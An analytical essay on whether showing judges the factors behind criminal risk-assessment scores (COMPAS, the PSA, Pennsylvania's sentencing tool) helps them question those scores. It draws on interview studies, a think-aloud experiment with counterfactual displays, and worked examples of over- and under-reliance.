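*Man and machine* (2026), a review of risk assessment and judicial decisions, notes that judges can draw on details of a case that an algorithm never receives, while algorithms may apply their recorded inputs more consistently. To identify what the tool left out, a judge needs a complete list of its factors, including those that added nothing to the defendant's score. Stevenson and Slobogin suggest that companies unwilling to publish their formulas could at least name the three most influential factors. That would help with James's age, but a judge could not tell whether a fact missing from the list was a less influential factor or had never been an input.

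Even when a tool omits a relevant factor, a judge is not always justified in adjusting the score. For example, a tool may ignore employment but count age. Because young people are more often out of work, the points it adds for youth already include part of the effect of unemployment. A judge who adds more for unemployment may then overestimate the risk.

In other cases the missing facts are obvious, but the decision-maker has no power to use them. ProPublica's *An algorithm deemed this nearly blind 70-year-old prisoner a “moderate risk”* (2025) describes Calvin Alexander, who was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence in Louisiana on drug charges. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade and kept a clean disciplinary record. His moderate rating made him ineligible for parole under state law. A full list of factors would not have helped him, because the board could no longer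 decide his case.

A judge who knows every factor and weight behind a score can still misread the risk it represents. Partnership on AI's *Requirement 4* warns that people tend to read a five-level scale as five equal slices of probability, so they take the top level to mean a risk of more than 80%. In a study of one pretrial tool with such a scale, only 35% of people at the highest level missed court or were arrested again. Counted separately, the rates of missed court dates and new arrests at every level fell within the range that readers would assign to the lowest. A judge could therefore believe that a defendant's risk was more than twice the observed rate. Adding a sentence such as "35 of every 100 people at this level missed court or were arrested again" would prevent that mistake.

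### The argument for showing the factors

The case for factor-level explanations rests on six claims:

1. A score should influence a decision only as far as it is sound for the case in hand.
2. A tool that is accurate on average can still produce an unsound score for one defendant.
3. Judges, or the lawyers in front of them, often know things that would expose the fault.
4. They can use this knowledge only if they can compare it with the facts and points behind the score.
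5. When they find a fault, they usually change the decision in the right direction.
6. The benefits outweigh the costs in reading time, misunderstanding and false confidence.

The claims about unsound scores and judges' knowledge are fairly secure. Rodríguez's false answer is an example of the first, and *Man and machine* supports the second. Whether judges act well on what they find, and whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, depends on how judges behave. *Man and machine* also warns that an accurate tool may fail to improve decisions when judges treat it as advice. The same could be true of an accurate explanation. For instance, when Yacoby and colleagues showed pretrial judges counterfactuals, the judges at first mistook the hypothetical changes for facts about the defendant.

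*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) suggests that judges and lawyers might have demanded a more useful tool if they had known that COMPAS depended largely on age and criminal history. This benefit would extend beyond a single case, and it requires only a published formula, not an explanation in each defendant's report.

### Objections and replies

Judges can partly rebuild the factors behind a score from the case file when the tool is simple and public. Pennsylvania's sentencing tool, for example, has a public formula that uses only age, gender and facts from the criminal record. But a judge would first have to know the formula, and Stevenson and Slobogin cite a survey in which only 29% of Virginia judges called themselves very familiar with their state's sentencing tool, while 22% were unfamiliar or only slightly familiar with it. The judge would also be using the facts as the judge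 finds them, which may differ from what staff entered. If the judge counts two convictions and the clerk entered three, a judge who sees only "high risk" will notice the difference only if it changes the band. With a secret tool such as COMPAS, nobody outside the company can do the calculation.

Another objection is that listing factors without their weights can mislead. A judge who sees age in a list of seven factors may assume that it counts for about a seventh of the score and not ask further, and Stevenson and Slobogin conclude that naming the factors "will not be enough". They propose showing the points for each factor as well, which they think is practical for tools with about a dozen inputs or fewer. This works less well for complex models, where the explanation is often a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models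 for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that such an imitation can't match the original everywhere. If it agrees in 90% of cases, it gives the wrong account in the other 10%, and the judge can't tell which cases those are.

Rudin's example is ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, which built a linear model that depended on race and then accused COMPAS of depending on race too. She wrote that COMPAS appears to be non-linear and may not use race beyond race's links with age and criminal history. The same caution applies to Stevenson and Slobogin's reconstruction, which left 28% of the variation unexplained. The better response to this objection is to use tools simple enough to show directly, as Rudin and *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* recommend.

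People may also miss a flaw that is in front of them, or see it and not act on it. Partnership on AI cites a voting experiment in which people reviewing their own choices on a confirmation screen missed the researchers' changes more than half the time, even after a careful redesign of the screen. Busy judges reading someone else's record could easily do worse. Rodríguez's evaluator saw the flaw and agreed to correct it, but the score did not change. Displaying the factors is therefore not enough, but it may still be necessary, because a judge who knows about an error can give the score less weight even if nobody reissues it, while a judge who never sees the factors has no reason to.

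The most worrying possibility is that an explanation helps the judge justify the score rather than question it. *Escaping the "Interpreter's Trap"*, an author's summary of their paper on COMPAS in the journal *AI & Society*, argues that judges take a greater risk by departing from a high score than by following it. A judge who follows the score can point to science if the decision is later criticised, while one who departs from it has to defend a personal opinion and takes the blame if the defendant commits another crime. The summary argues that a phrase such as "prior arrests" therefore mainly gives the judge a respectable reason to do what the score already suggested. The judge may feel better informed without having checked anything.

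Babic and Cohen (2024) argue in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”* that current explanation methods often fail to meet the conditions that would justify making explainability a moral or legal requirement. Some explanations may even be designed to mislead. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When AI Transparency Backfires*, a biased model can be made to look fair in the charts that are supposed to show how it works.

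The trap argument is theoretical, built on a case study of COMPAS, and mainly targets explanations added afterwards to models that nobody can inspect. The author recommends models that are transparent from the start, together with a right to contest their output, and calls such models necessary but not sufficient. A points table also gives a judge a ready-made reason, but one that other people can challenge. A defence lawyer can prove that one of three convictions belongs to someone else, and an appeal court can ask whether the guidelines had already counted the other two. A bare "high risk" label gives them little to challenge. The trap is a much stronger objection if the lawyer never sees the table or has no chance to respond.

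### Good questioning is not frequent questioning

Settling these disputes requires knowing whether judges rely on a tool appropriately, which means following it where it is right for the case and departing from it where it is wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) stresses that appropriate reliance requires both at the same time. Counting how often judges disagree with the tool is therefore not enough.

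Suppose two judges see the same 100 scores, 20 of which are wrong. Each case has only two possible decisions, so a judge who departs from a wrong score gets the case right.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Follows every score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departs from wrong scores | 6 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Departs from right scores | 24 of 80 | 6 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Total departures | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| Cases decided correctly | 62 | 88 | 80 |

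Judge B questions scores less often than Judge A but more accurately. Judge A overrules 30% of the wrong scores and 30% of the right ones, as would be expected if A chose cases at random. The number of correct decisions is the 80 right scores, plus the wrong scores overruled, minus the right scores overruled, so A would have done better by accepting every score.

Total accuracy can also mislead. A judge who departs from 10 wrong scores and 10 right ones decides 80 cases correctly, as many as a judge who follows every score. For this reason, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, distinguishes accuracy from over-reliance, which is following wrong advice, and under-reliance, which is rejecting right advice. It found 13 studies that measured over-reliance and only 8 that measured under-reliance. A study that measures only over-reliance would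 count the 6 wrong scores Judge A rejected but miss the 24 right scores A also rejected.

The arithmetic assumes that somebody knows which 20 scores are wrong. A miscalculated score is plainly wrong, but a correctly calculated one gives only a probability. If 35 of every 100 people in a band reoffend, an estimate of 35% is right for the band, and no single person's later conduct can refute it. The outcome data also have gaps, because a defendant in prison has little chance to commit the crimes outside that the tool predicted. Singh and Castillo note that a return to prison does not always indicate reoffending. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen (2024) argue in *Making a Murderer* that a risk prediction may help to cause the crime it predicts, which would make a harmful score look accurate in the records.

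Sentencing adds another difficulty because preventing reoffending is only one of its aims. A judge might accept that James is as likely to reoffend as Carl and still give him a much shorter sentence, because an 18-year-old with a marijuana charge deserves less punishment. In a table of departures, that decision would look like one of Judge A's mistakes, even though the judge never doubted the score. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a known error in a case file, such as another person's conviction, and checking whether judges notice it and discount the points it added.

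## Interviews with judges shown only a label or a score

Interviews can show whether judges look at a risk score and what they take it to mean, but not how many wrong scores they would catch, because the interviewer doesn't know which scores were wrong. Two interview studies covered places where judges received a label without the factors behind it. One was of sentencing courts in Pennsylvania, where almost all judges ignored the tool. The other was of a Wisconsin county that used COMPAS before and after trial, where practitioners relied on it heavily.

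### How the score disappeared from Pennsylvania's form

Pennsylvania nearly gave its judges one of the fullest displays of any sentencing tool. Under the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's proposal of April 2018, software would have produced a summary for each defendant, listing the factors and their points, the reoffending rate at each score, the risk category and the tool's accuracy. The judge would have had to consider the summary before sentencing and announce the defendant's risk category in open court.

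Pruss counts more than 100 public submissions on the tool between 2017 and 2019, overwhelmingly negative, from civil liberties groups, academics and community organisations. Many argued that the tool would reproduce racial bias in policing and the courts. Commission staff told her that they could not abandon it because the 2010 statute required one, so they gradually removed the most disputed parts.

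The Pennsylvania Bar Association suggested hiding the score from judges. According to the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's July 2019 notice, the association's delegates voted unanimously to reject the tool but also offered a fallback. They argued that if the aim was to get more pre-sentence reports written, judges did not need to see the risk assessment. Probation offices could prepare the reports on their own initiative, and a rule could bar lawyers from telling the judge the result. The association thought that withholding a concrete number would be less prejudicial to defendants. This is a serious argument, since a judge cannot lengthen a sentence because of a score the judge never learns.

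The commission, which described its approach as "complete transparency", accepted the suggestion and dropped both the summary and the risk labels. But it did not adopt the bar association's proposal to send judges reports automatically. The rule in the Pennsylvania Code only encourages courts to work out procedures for obtaining the extra information. In practice, the tool still depends on a judge ordering a report, and the judge no longer knows why the tool recommends one.

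The AI Now Institute (2019), commenting with a New York University law centre, described the fuller assessments as part of the commission's attempt to answer its critics. The commission adopted the tool that September by 7 votes to 2, according to the Associated Press report *New risk-analysis approved for use by Pennsylvania judges* (2019). The adopted version left judges with only a small text box on the sentencing guideline form, which reads "Additional Information" if the defendant is low or high risk and "NA" if the defendant is in between. Hannah Sassaman, a Philadelphia organiser, told reporters that this version would be "considerably less damaging" than the earlier ones.

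### Fifteen judges and a box on a form

Pruss interviewed 15 criminal court judges, three probation officers and four current or former commission staff, a total of 22 people, although her abstract and her summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute both give 23. Her breakdown by county confirms the number of judges, with five in Philadelphia, four in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, and two each in Dauphin, Delaware and York.

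Pruss approached 86 judges, and about one in six agreed to talk. Those who did probably knew more than usual about risk assessment, since some who declined gave their lack of knowledge as the reason. Two consultants from the Coalition to Abolish Death by Incarceration, a group that had testified against the tool, advised on the questions, and Pruss discloses that she supports campaigns against such technology. The commission's own data also showed no change in how often judges ordered pre-sentence reports after the tool arrived, which makes it less likely that these views shaped the findings.

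Only two of the 15 judges said they regularly consulted the tool, and neither could recall a case where it had affected the decision to order a report. Several asked Pruss to show them where the recommendation appeared on what one called "the world's least user-friendly form". Another judge could not believe that the county used such a tool and phoned a supervisor during the interview. All but two held at least one false belief about it, such as that it displayed risk scores, that it covered drink-driving cases or that the judge had to do something to generate the result.

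The commission had promised six months of training from January 2020, but staff told Pruss that the pandemic derailed their information campaign. Training might not have helped much anyway, since one judge was attending an online education session in the background during the interview with Pruss.

Most judges who did know about the tool did not find its advice useful, because they had already decided when to order a report. Some ordered one in every trial case, some only in serious cases and some almost never. Nearly half did not find the reports helpful. In many counties, including Philadelphia and Allegheny, judges could get the same information by talking to the defendant. A report can also take 60 days or longer, and one judge refused to leave a defendant in jail for another eight weeks just because a computer program recommended a report. A probation officer who had feared "a flood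 of cases" was relieved that it never came.

### A label that judges can read backwards

One judge told Pruss that people know the recommendation comes from a risk tool, so "Additional Information" may raise concern about how dangerous the defendant is. Pruss does not report how many judges drew that conclusion. It would usually be wrong. In the commission's sample, about 18% of people were rated low risk and 4% high risk, so roughly four out of five "Additional Information" notices would concern low-risk defendants.

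A judge could guess from the defendant's age and record whether the risk is unusually high or unusually low, and the bar association accepted that judges might have "an inkling". But a judge who does this is estimating the risk without the tool, and learns from the notice only that the risk is unusual in one direction or the other.

"NA" can hide a mistake in the score. Suppose a wrong entry in the court database adds one point to the score of a defendant who should have 4. A score of 5 is typical risk, so the form reads "NA" when it should have prompted the judge to look into an alternative to prison. Neither the judge nor the defence lawyer sees the score, so they can't notice that it looks too high. Hiding the score protects defendants from the prejudice of a high score, but it also makes it harder for low-risk defendants to claim the benefit of theirs.

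### What the judges wanted to see

Over half of the judges would have preferred different information at sentencing. Some wanted to know how the tool arrived at its result ("Show me the math"). Others would have settled for the words high, moderate or low. One wanted to hear only about low-risk defendants and another only about high-risk ones. Judges also asked for a fuller assessment of risk and treatment needs, and for evidence on how different sentences affect reoffending.

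Only the request for the math clearly calls for a factor-level explanation, and Pruss does not say how many judges made it. The summary the commission withdrew would have met much of that request. Any judge can still look up the points table, but one who doesn't know the tool exists is unlikely to do so.

The fuller assessment of needs was also more readily available than the judges' requests suggest. According to the commission's 2019 notice, probation offices in all but two counties already used such assessments, but mostly after sentencing, to decide how closely to supervise people on probation or county parole. The commission estimated that its proposal would require only 11% more assessments if offices did this work before sentencing instead.

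Some judges did question the tool. Two thought age an unfair factor because police are more likely to stop members of minorities when they are young. Another cited the Carnegie Mellon review's doubts about the high-risk category. The judges needed only public information about the tool to make these informed objections. But nobody could have used the form to object to a particular defendant's score. One judge believed that the tool was biased in favour of sex offenders, which was wrong according to Pruss. Nothing on the form corrected that belief, but a table of points for each offence type would have given the judge something to check it against.

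### Did the bare label cause the neglect?

Pruss gives an organisational explanation. Counties had their own established habits for pre-sentence reports, the commission had weakened the tool in response to its critics, and information about it was poorly communicated to judges. She rejects the simpler explanation that judges distrust algorithms. Roughly half of the judges did worry that a formula would ignore a defendant's humanity, and several thought experienced judges did not need one. But these objections usually came up later in the interview, when she asked about concerns, and a slim majority supported risk assessment at some stage of the criminal process.

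Another possible explanation is that judges ignored the tool because a bare label gave them too little information to use. The requests for other information support this explanation, and it partly overlaps with Pruss's, which includes the removal of the score as a cause. But it cannot explain the judges who had never noticed the label. Judges who thought the tool displayed scores also ignored it, so the lack of a score can hardly have been their reason.

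Counties that use the Ohio risk assessment provide a rough comparison, since probation staff there complete a much more detailed assessment and include it in the pre-sentence report. Some of the four judges Pruss found to be strong advocates of risk assessment worked in these counties. One preferred the Ohio tool to the commission's because it was "shinier and faster", and two probation officers agreed that it was better. Yet judges typically said that pre-sentence reports, even those with the fuller assessment, had never dramatically changed their minds about a sentence. A chief probation officer said that many judges did not really understand how risk information applied to their work.

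More detail therefore made the assessment more popular but not noticeably more influential. This comparison doesn't show whether factor-level explanations help judges question a score, because Pruss does not describe how much of the Ohio scoring the judges saw. A fair test would have given some Pennsylvania courts the commission's 2018 summary and others only the bare notice, with the same training for both, but the state introduced only the notice.

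Pruss's interviews date from the tool's first three years, and there is little sign that the display has changed since. The Pennsylvania Code, in a text current to November 2024, still provides only for a recommendation to obtain additional information. The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's risk assessment page lists no version later than July 2020. The commission's *Reports and Publications* page includes a revalidation, but retesting how well the tool predicts does not by itself change what judges see. The sentencing guidelines around the tool have changed more, and the commission's *New Data Snapshot* (2026) covers the introduction of their eighth edition.

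### Ignoring a score and questioning it

A judge ignores a tool if they would have made the same decision whatever its output. A judge who questions a score may still follow it, so compliance figures cannot show whether a judge ignored the score or questioned it.

Suppose the Pennsylvania tool recommends additional information for 22 of every 100 defendants, as in the commission's sample. A judge who orders a report in every case matches all 22 recommendations, and one who never orders a report matches none. A judge who orders reports in a third of cases, for reasons unrelated to the tool, matches about seven. The first judge appears to rely on the tool and the second to reject it, though none of the three has looked at its recommendations.

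State rules add to the confusion. When the tool recommends additional information, the judge must record on the form whether the court received and considered any, and the judge who always orders reports can truthfully answer "yes" every time.

Comparing the rate of reports before and after the tool's introduction, as the commission did, is a better test because it accounts for existing habits. But an unchanged rate could still mean either that judges ignored the recommendations or that they considered and rejected them. The interviews settle this, because judges who had to ask where the recommendation was had not been weighing it. Pruss calls the judges' behaviour "resistance", which reasonably describes the outcome, but many of them were not knowingly resisting.

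### Eau Claire, where judges ask for the score

Hartmann and Wenzelburger (2021), in *Uncertainty, risk and the use of algorithms in policy decisions*, found nearly the opposite behaviour in Eau Claire County, Wisconsin. They conducted six anonymous interviews in June 2019 with court officials, lawyers and county administrators, among others, and quote at least one judge. The county used two tools. The first, PROXY, needs only a person's age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests. People it rated medium or high risk could go on to a 137-question COMPAS assessment if they agreed after consulting a lawyer.

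COMPAS gave practitioners a low, medium or high rating and a chart of the person's needs. This was more than Pennsylvania's notice gives, but it did not explain how the facts produced the rating. All the interviewees still welcomed it. One compared the old way of sentencing to throwing a dart at a board and praised the tools for bringing "a level of certainty" to the analysis of a person. Hartmann and Wenzelburger point out that this speaker was treating a risk score as more than the statistical probability it is.

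The tools had become part of the routine. One practitioner explained that when lawyers present an agreement to put someone on probation, the judge first asks, "Was a COMPAS done?" A lawyer who answers no needs a reason. In this account, the judge checks that the assessment was done, but nobody has to justify the score it produced.

Interviewees also credited the tools with making the system more lenient towards low-risk people. Before trial, a low COMPAS rating helped defence lawyers persuade prosecutors to defer or reduce charges for a first offence of dealing marijuana. In plea negotiations, it could quickly settle whether probation was necessary, which the two sides might once have argued over for months. These benefits may well be real, but six interviews cannot establish them. When the county first introduced COMPAS, public defenders could decide whether to share the results, and they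 had an obvious reason to share the low ones.

The same interviewee who described the quicker negotiations added that someone rated high risk on everything, with high scores for every need, clearly has a lot going on. Some COMPAS needs also feed into the risk score, so some of the bars may match because they are based on the same answers, even though the chart makes them look like separate measurements. A judge would need to see the items behind each bar to tell how much of the match comes from shared answers.

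Hartmann and Wenzelburger had expected practitioners to value the tool partly as protection from blame, which the interpreter's trap argument also predicts, but nobody mentioned this. The researchers had not asked about it directly, and they acknowledge that people may not have wanted to admit it. The few criticisms concerned possible discrimination and whether the data behind the tool suited Eau Claire. None of the quoted practitioners describes finding a wrong answer on a form or disputing someone's rating.

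The county was a likely place to find enthusiasm because it had volunteered for a national programme on evidence-based decisions, received coaching on how to interpret the statistics, and chosen COMPAS itself. Most of the interviewees had helped decide whether and how to introduce such tools. In Pennsylvania, the legislature ordered the tool, judges received little training, and the tool's advice concerned paperwork rather than the sentence. The contrast supports Pruss's view that organisation largely determines whether judges use a tool. It also shows that a tool can become heavily used even when no one can examine how it produces its ratings.

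### Distrust without checking

Angèle Christin observed legal professionals at work and interviewed them. Her *Algorithms in practice* (2017) compares the use of algorithms in criminal justice and web journalism. She later wrote *Technologies of Crime Prediction* with Sarah Brayne, who had studied police officers. It draws on fieldwork in a large urban police department and a midsized criminal court. Pruss describes the court tool as a pretrial one, so the evidence concerns release more than sentencing.

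Christin told Stanford News (2017) that many judges and prosecutors do not use risk-scoring tools, and that many people in criminal justice doubt the reliability of those made by for-profit companies. A former prosecutor preferred to look at "actual behaviors" and called the tools' inputs controversial. The article does not describe what the tools' reports displayed, so it is unclear whether seeing the factors would have changed anyone's mind. The prosecutor's objection applies to every score, so a person could hold it without reading one.

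Some forms of resistance to algorithms make their scores harder to question. According to Pruss, Brayne and Christin found that police officers and legal professionals feared the technology would limit their discretion and let managers monitor their work. Some stalled, and others manipulated the data until the system was useless. A judge who later received a score calculated from such data would have more reason to check it, but would be less likely to find reliable records to check it against.

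Judges can also use a score without trusting or checking it. Esthappan interviewed judges in four large criminal courts about pretrial hearings and found, according to the American Bar Foundation (2024), that they invoked risk scores selectively to legitimise punitive decisions. A judge who cites a high score when it supports detention and passes over a low one uses the tool without testing either score.

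## Interviews with judges who see the factors behind the score

A judge who knows which facts went into a score can object that a defendant's score is high for a bad reason. Some judges in three studies of pretrial release did this, and a survey in Virginia adds evidence from sentencing. None of the researchers planted errors in the files or checked whether the judges' objections were right, so the studies are better evidence of how judges question a score than of how well they do it.

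DeMichele and colleagues interviewed judges in three cities that adopted the PSA early. Yacoby and colleagues asked eight judges from districts with the PSA to think aloud while they decided invented cases. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024) draws on interviews with 27 judges in four large courts, each of which used a different tool. *Judging Risk* (Garrett and Monahan, 2019) summarises the Virginia survey, which was mailed to every judge in the state who sentences felonies.

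### What the judges had in front of them

| Study | Judges and date | Stage and tool | What the judges saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeMichele and colleagues | Number not stated, three cities, published 2021 | Pretrial release, PSA | Scores and a recommendation; the article does not describe the printout |
| Yacoby and colleagues | 8 judges, two states, published 2022 | Pretrial release (invented cases), PSA | Charge, factor values, scores and recommendation, then counterfactuals |
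| Esthappan | 27 of 61 judges, four courts, July 2022 to July 2023 | Pretrial release, four different tools | A score; the article lists each tool's factors but not what the report displayed |
| Garrett and Monahan | 85 replies (53%), November 2017 to January 2018 | Sentencing, Nonviolent Risk Assessment | A worksheet with the factors and the resulting recommendation |

We know exactly what judges saw only in the think-aloud study, because the researchers built the display. It showed the charge, personal details and factor values in blue boxes and the tool's scores and recommendation in red ones, but not the points for each factor. The judges DeMichele and colleagues interviewed knew the PSA's factors well enough to argue about them, and may have had a printout like Utah's, which lists the factor values.

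The four courts in Esthappan's study are harder to classify. All four tools used age, current and pending charges, and the defendant's record. Three also used drug or alcohol use and education or employment, two used home and family life, and one used attitudes. Pretrial officers presented the scores in court and explained them when necessary. The judges often knew which factors went into a score, but they may have learned this from the officers, from training or from the rest of the file. Their interviews are therefore evidence about judges who know the factors, but may not be evidence about judges whose reports show them.

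### Comparing the tool's factors with their own

DeMichele and colleagues spent about two days in each of three cities, one on the East Coast with about a million people, one in the Midwest with 500,000 and one on the West Coast with 250,000. Their interviews with judges lasted 45 to 90 minutes. The judges already had their own lists of what mattered. They wanted to know about the defendant's criminal record and past violence, whether the current charge involved a weapon or an injury, and what the victim had said.

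Judges' views of the PSA's usefulness depended heavily on how much its factors overlapped with that list. The judges who liked it best said it quickly brought together the missed hearings, violence charges and recent convictions they would have looked for anyway. They usually agreed with its recommendations and thought it would help less experienced colleagues more than themselves. One judge praised its reliability but said he would override it if he knew the defendant had mental health problems or saw a weapons charge.

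If a judge and a tool consider the same factors, that is only weak evidence that the score is sound, since both can give too much weight to a factor such as prior convictions. Disagreement is also hard to interpret. Some judges had previously used a tool with other factors, and dropping those factors felt like a rejection of years of practice. One judge found it hard to accept releasing a person charged with burglary, even though the data suggested that he would not commit another. In a case like that, the judge's intuition may need correcting. Seeing the factors helps a judge find the source of a disagreement with the tool, but outcome data is needed to determine which is right.

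The judges also disagreed about what the PSA leaves out. One said that training and experience had taught people to associate substance abuse, stable housing and community ties with risk. Another was glad that her court no longer asked about community ties and jobs, because poor, unemployed and homeless people had been less likely to be released under the old criteria. Both judges could be right, since a fact can predict missed hearings and still be an unfair reason to keep someone in jail.

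Domestic violence was the most common example of missing information. Several judges wanted to see the defendant's history of violence, any earlier domestic incidents, the police report, the victim's statement and a lethality assessment, which estimates the danger that an abuser will kill the victim. They considered overriding the recommendation when a victim was afraid. The PSA has no factor for the victim's fear or for earlier incidents that never led to a conviction.

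But the tool already covers part of one item on the judges' list. A prior violent conviction raises two of the PSA's totals, so a judge who sees a high score and then adds more for that conviction counts it twice. A judge who sees the factor values can avoid this and add only what is missing, such as the victim's statement.

Some judges accepted the prediction but rejected the recommendation. One described people who repeatedly return to court on public nuisance charges. The PSA rated them as very likely to miss hearings, and the local policy recommended against release. She thought this recommendation counterproductive, was inclined to override it, and wanted some alternative to jail. A more accurate score would not have resolved her objection to the policy.

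Another judge questioned how to interpret entries that are accurate. She said that police stop, search and charge men of colour more often, which makes these men more likely to have a prior conviction when they next come to court. She added that defendants may miss a hearing because they lack transport, not because they are a danger to the public. A judge can raise these points only if she knows that convictions and missed hearings are factors in the score, and she needs facts about the particular defendant to apply them.

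The judges could see the factors behind a score but not how often the PSA was wrong. One guessed that judges are right 50% of the time, the PSA 60%, and the two together 80%. DeMichele and colleagues did not test these figures. Another judge wanted to know what share of people with a given score came back to court. Others asked for results from their own area, because factors that predict well in one place may predict badly in another.

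### Reading the factors before the score

The eight judges in the think-aloud study had an average of 16.4 years on the bench. Yacoby and colleagues started from 500 real cases in an Iowa county, selected men charged with non-violent crimes, and invented their names and other personal details. The judges talked through the cases in individual video calls of about an hour and completed an average of 4.4 cases each, or about 35 in total.

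Three of the eight judges said they relied more on the factors than on the scores. One called the factor box "the most important to me" and singled out pending charges, missed hearings and violent offences. Two others stressed the charge or the alleged facts of the case, which the PSA mostly does not consider. One of these two admitted never looking at PSA recommendations in court.

The researchers' own description suggests that judges read less carefully. Judges looked first at the seriousness of the charge and the violence flag, then scanned the factors for anything unusual or inconsistent. If nothing stood out, they went on to the recommendation. A quick scan could catch an impossible combination, such as a prison sentence for someone with no convictions, but it would probably miss a plausible false entry, such as a second missed hearing that belonged to someone else.

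One judge disputed a score of 2 for new criminal activity, given to a defendant who was 20 or younger and had no criminal history. The judge seemed to think that the score counted charges, and could not see how a man with only one charge had reached 2. His age alone explains the score, because under the published points anyone 22 or younger scores at least 2.

The factor values prompted this judge to object to the score, but the objection was weak because the judge misunderstood how the score was connected to the defendant's age, which appeared on the same screen. A line reading "aged 22 or younger: 2 points" would have removed the confusion about charges. The judge could then have asked the more useful question of whether a young man with a clean record should get a higher score because of his age.

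### Counterfactuals that judges took for facts

After each decision, Yacoby and colleagues showed the judge counterfactual explanations and asked whether the decision should change. One box listed single changes to the defendant's factors that would have led to a less restrictive recommendation, and another listed changes that would have led to a more restrictive one. The judges had already completed a tutorial and answered questions that tested whether they understood the format.

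All eight judges at first mistook the hypothetical changes for facts about the defendant. One, shown a version with one missed hearing instead of two, asked whether the defendant now had only one. Another reached "an impasse" because the boxes pointed in opposite directions and could not both be true of the same man. Some judges asked what the hypothetical pending charge was for. That would be a sensible question about a real charge, but the PSA adds the same points for any pending charge, however serious.

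A judge who mistook a hypothetical conviction for a real one might detain someone because of it, even though the display was meant to help judges question the score. Yacoby and colleagues warn that this would probably violate the defendant's right to due process.

Once the researchers explained that nothing about the defendant had changed, the judges disregarded the counterfactuals and kept their decisions. One asked, "If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?" Another was now "even more firmly convinced" that the decision had been right. The judges did not treat the counterfactuals as information about how easily the tool's recommendation could change.

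The researchers suspected that poor instructions were to blame. The first four judges had learned what a counterfactual was but not how to use one. For the other four, the researchers added a live presentation with an example about age. If a recommendation would change between the ages of 22 and 23, a judge who thinks the difference is unimportant can adjust for it. These judges could explain the idea back, but they handled the cases the same way as the first four. A clear explanation at the start was not enough, though longer training might have worked better.

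One judge from the first group could imagine exceptions. If changing a single fact moved the recommendation from a monthly phone call to electronic monitoring or home detention, the judge would want someone to explain why the PSA was so sensitive. But the judge's first worry was that the original recommendation might not be restrictive enough. A large jump shows that the recommendation depends heavily on one fact, but not whether the recommendation is too strict or too lenient.

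The same judge described a better use for counterfactuals in a hearing where lawyers can supply more information. If the recommendation depends on a missed hearing from more than two years ago, the judge could ask what was happening in the defendant's life at the time, learn that he has since been through treatment, and give it less weight. The counterfactual shows the judge which fact to ask about, and the answer comes from evidence about the real defendant.

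Yacoby and colleagues think legal training explains the judges' reactions. Lawyers often reason about what would have happened otherwise. In a negligence case, for example, they ask whether the victim would still have been hurt if the defendant had acted more carefully. There, they imagine a change to an action at issue in the case. The study's counterfactuals instead changed the defendant's criminal history, which he could no longer alter, and the release decision did not depend on whether his past might have been different.

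This explanation is plausible, but one of the researchers' examples of legal reasoning complicates it. In some discrimination cases, a court asks whether a manager would have made the same decision about an employee of another race or gender. The court imagines a change to the employee in order to examine the manager's decision, much as a counterfactual changes a fact about the defendant in order to examine a risk tool's score. Judges might therefore find counterfactuals more natural if the display made clear that the tool, not the defendant, is under examination. The study did not test such a display.

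The order of events may also have mattered, because judges saw the counterfactuals only after deciding each case, and using them would have meant revising a decision they had just explained aloud. Many also said that the recommendation had little influence on them. A judge who has relied mostly on the charge has no strong reason to change the decision on learning that the recommendation is sensitive. The study is good evidence that judges can misread this display, but weaker evidence that counterfactuals could never help a judge who relies heavily on the tool.

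### What happens when there is no time

Judges told Esthappan that release hearings lasted from 30 seconds to 15 minutes, most often about five. One judge received the reports as the case was being called. The think-aloud judges spent nearly 14 minutes per case, if the hour, including the tutorial, is divided evenly. Talking aloud and looking at counterfactuals took some of that time, but these judges still had a better chance to read the factors than many judges have in court.

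Judge Brown, one of Esthappan's interviewees, described two ways he uses the score. When it suggests that someone should not be released, he looks for the facts that produced it and decides whether he agrees. But when he has rushed into court unprepared, he turns straight to the score because he doesn't have time to read the rest of the file. He then uses it to guess what the prosecutor will ask for, so he has one less thing to worry about.

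His account suggests that a judge with the same tool and the same report can scrutinize a score more closely on some days than on others. It also shows why time pressure is such a problem for factor-level explanations, since judges have the most use for a ready-made summary when they have little time to check it. Most of the judges Esthappan interviewed knew that scores could contain errors, but used them anyway when they lacked time and information.

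Some judges save time by checking only certain scores. One judge in a think-aloud study would accept the PSA's advice at a score of 1 or 6 but go back to the individual factors at 3, 4 or 5. Judge Williams, in Esthappan's study, found very high and very low scores more useful than middling ones. Checking only the middling scores is reasonable if extreme scores are usually right, but it leaves mistakes in the extreme scores unexamined.

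Suppose a defendant should have 8 points on the PSA's new-arrest scale, which converts to a score of 5, but a clerk wrongly records a misdemeanor conviction. That adds 1 point and raises the score to 6. The think-aloud judge would have read the factors behind a 5 but might accept a 6 without reading them, and so miss the error.

Preparing in advance would help, but Esthappan reports that judges had only the police's written arrest reports before hearings began, so even a judge who read them carefully would first see the risk score in court. None of these studies compared the same judges with more and less time. The evidence about time pressure therefore comes from what judges said about their own habits, though Brown's account is credible, partly because it is unflattering to him.

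### Rejecting some scores and citing others

In the clearest example from Esthappan's interviews, Judge Garcia rejected a score because of the factors behind it. The defendant was 62 and charged with possessing about 0.1 gram of crack. His score was high, and the pretrial officers recommended maximum conditions or electronic monitoring if she released him. She refused to follow the recommendation because the score reflected "a long criminal history".

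Garcia could not have reasoned this way from a risk label alone. She needed to know that the man's record was responsible for the score, so that she could ask whether old offences were good evidence about a 62-year-old with a tiny amount of a drug. Her explanation leaves open whether she doubted the prediction that he would be arrested again, or accepted that he might be but thought another possession charge too minor to justify monitoring him.

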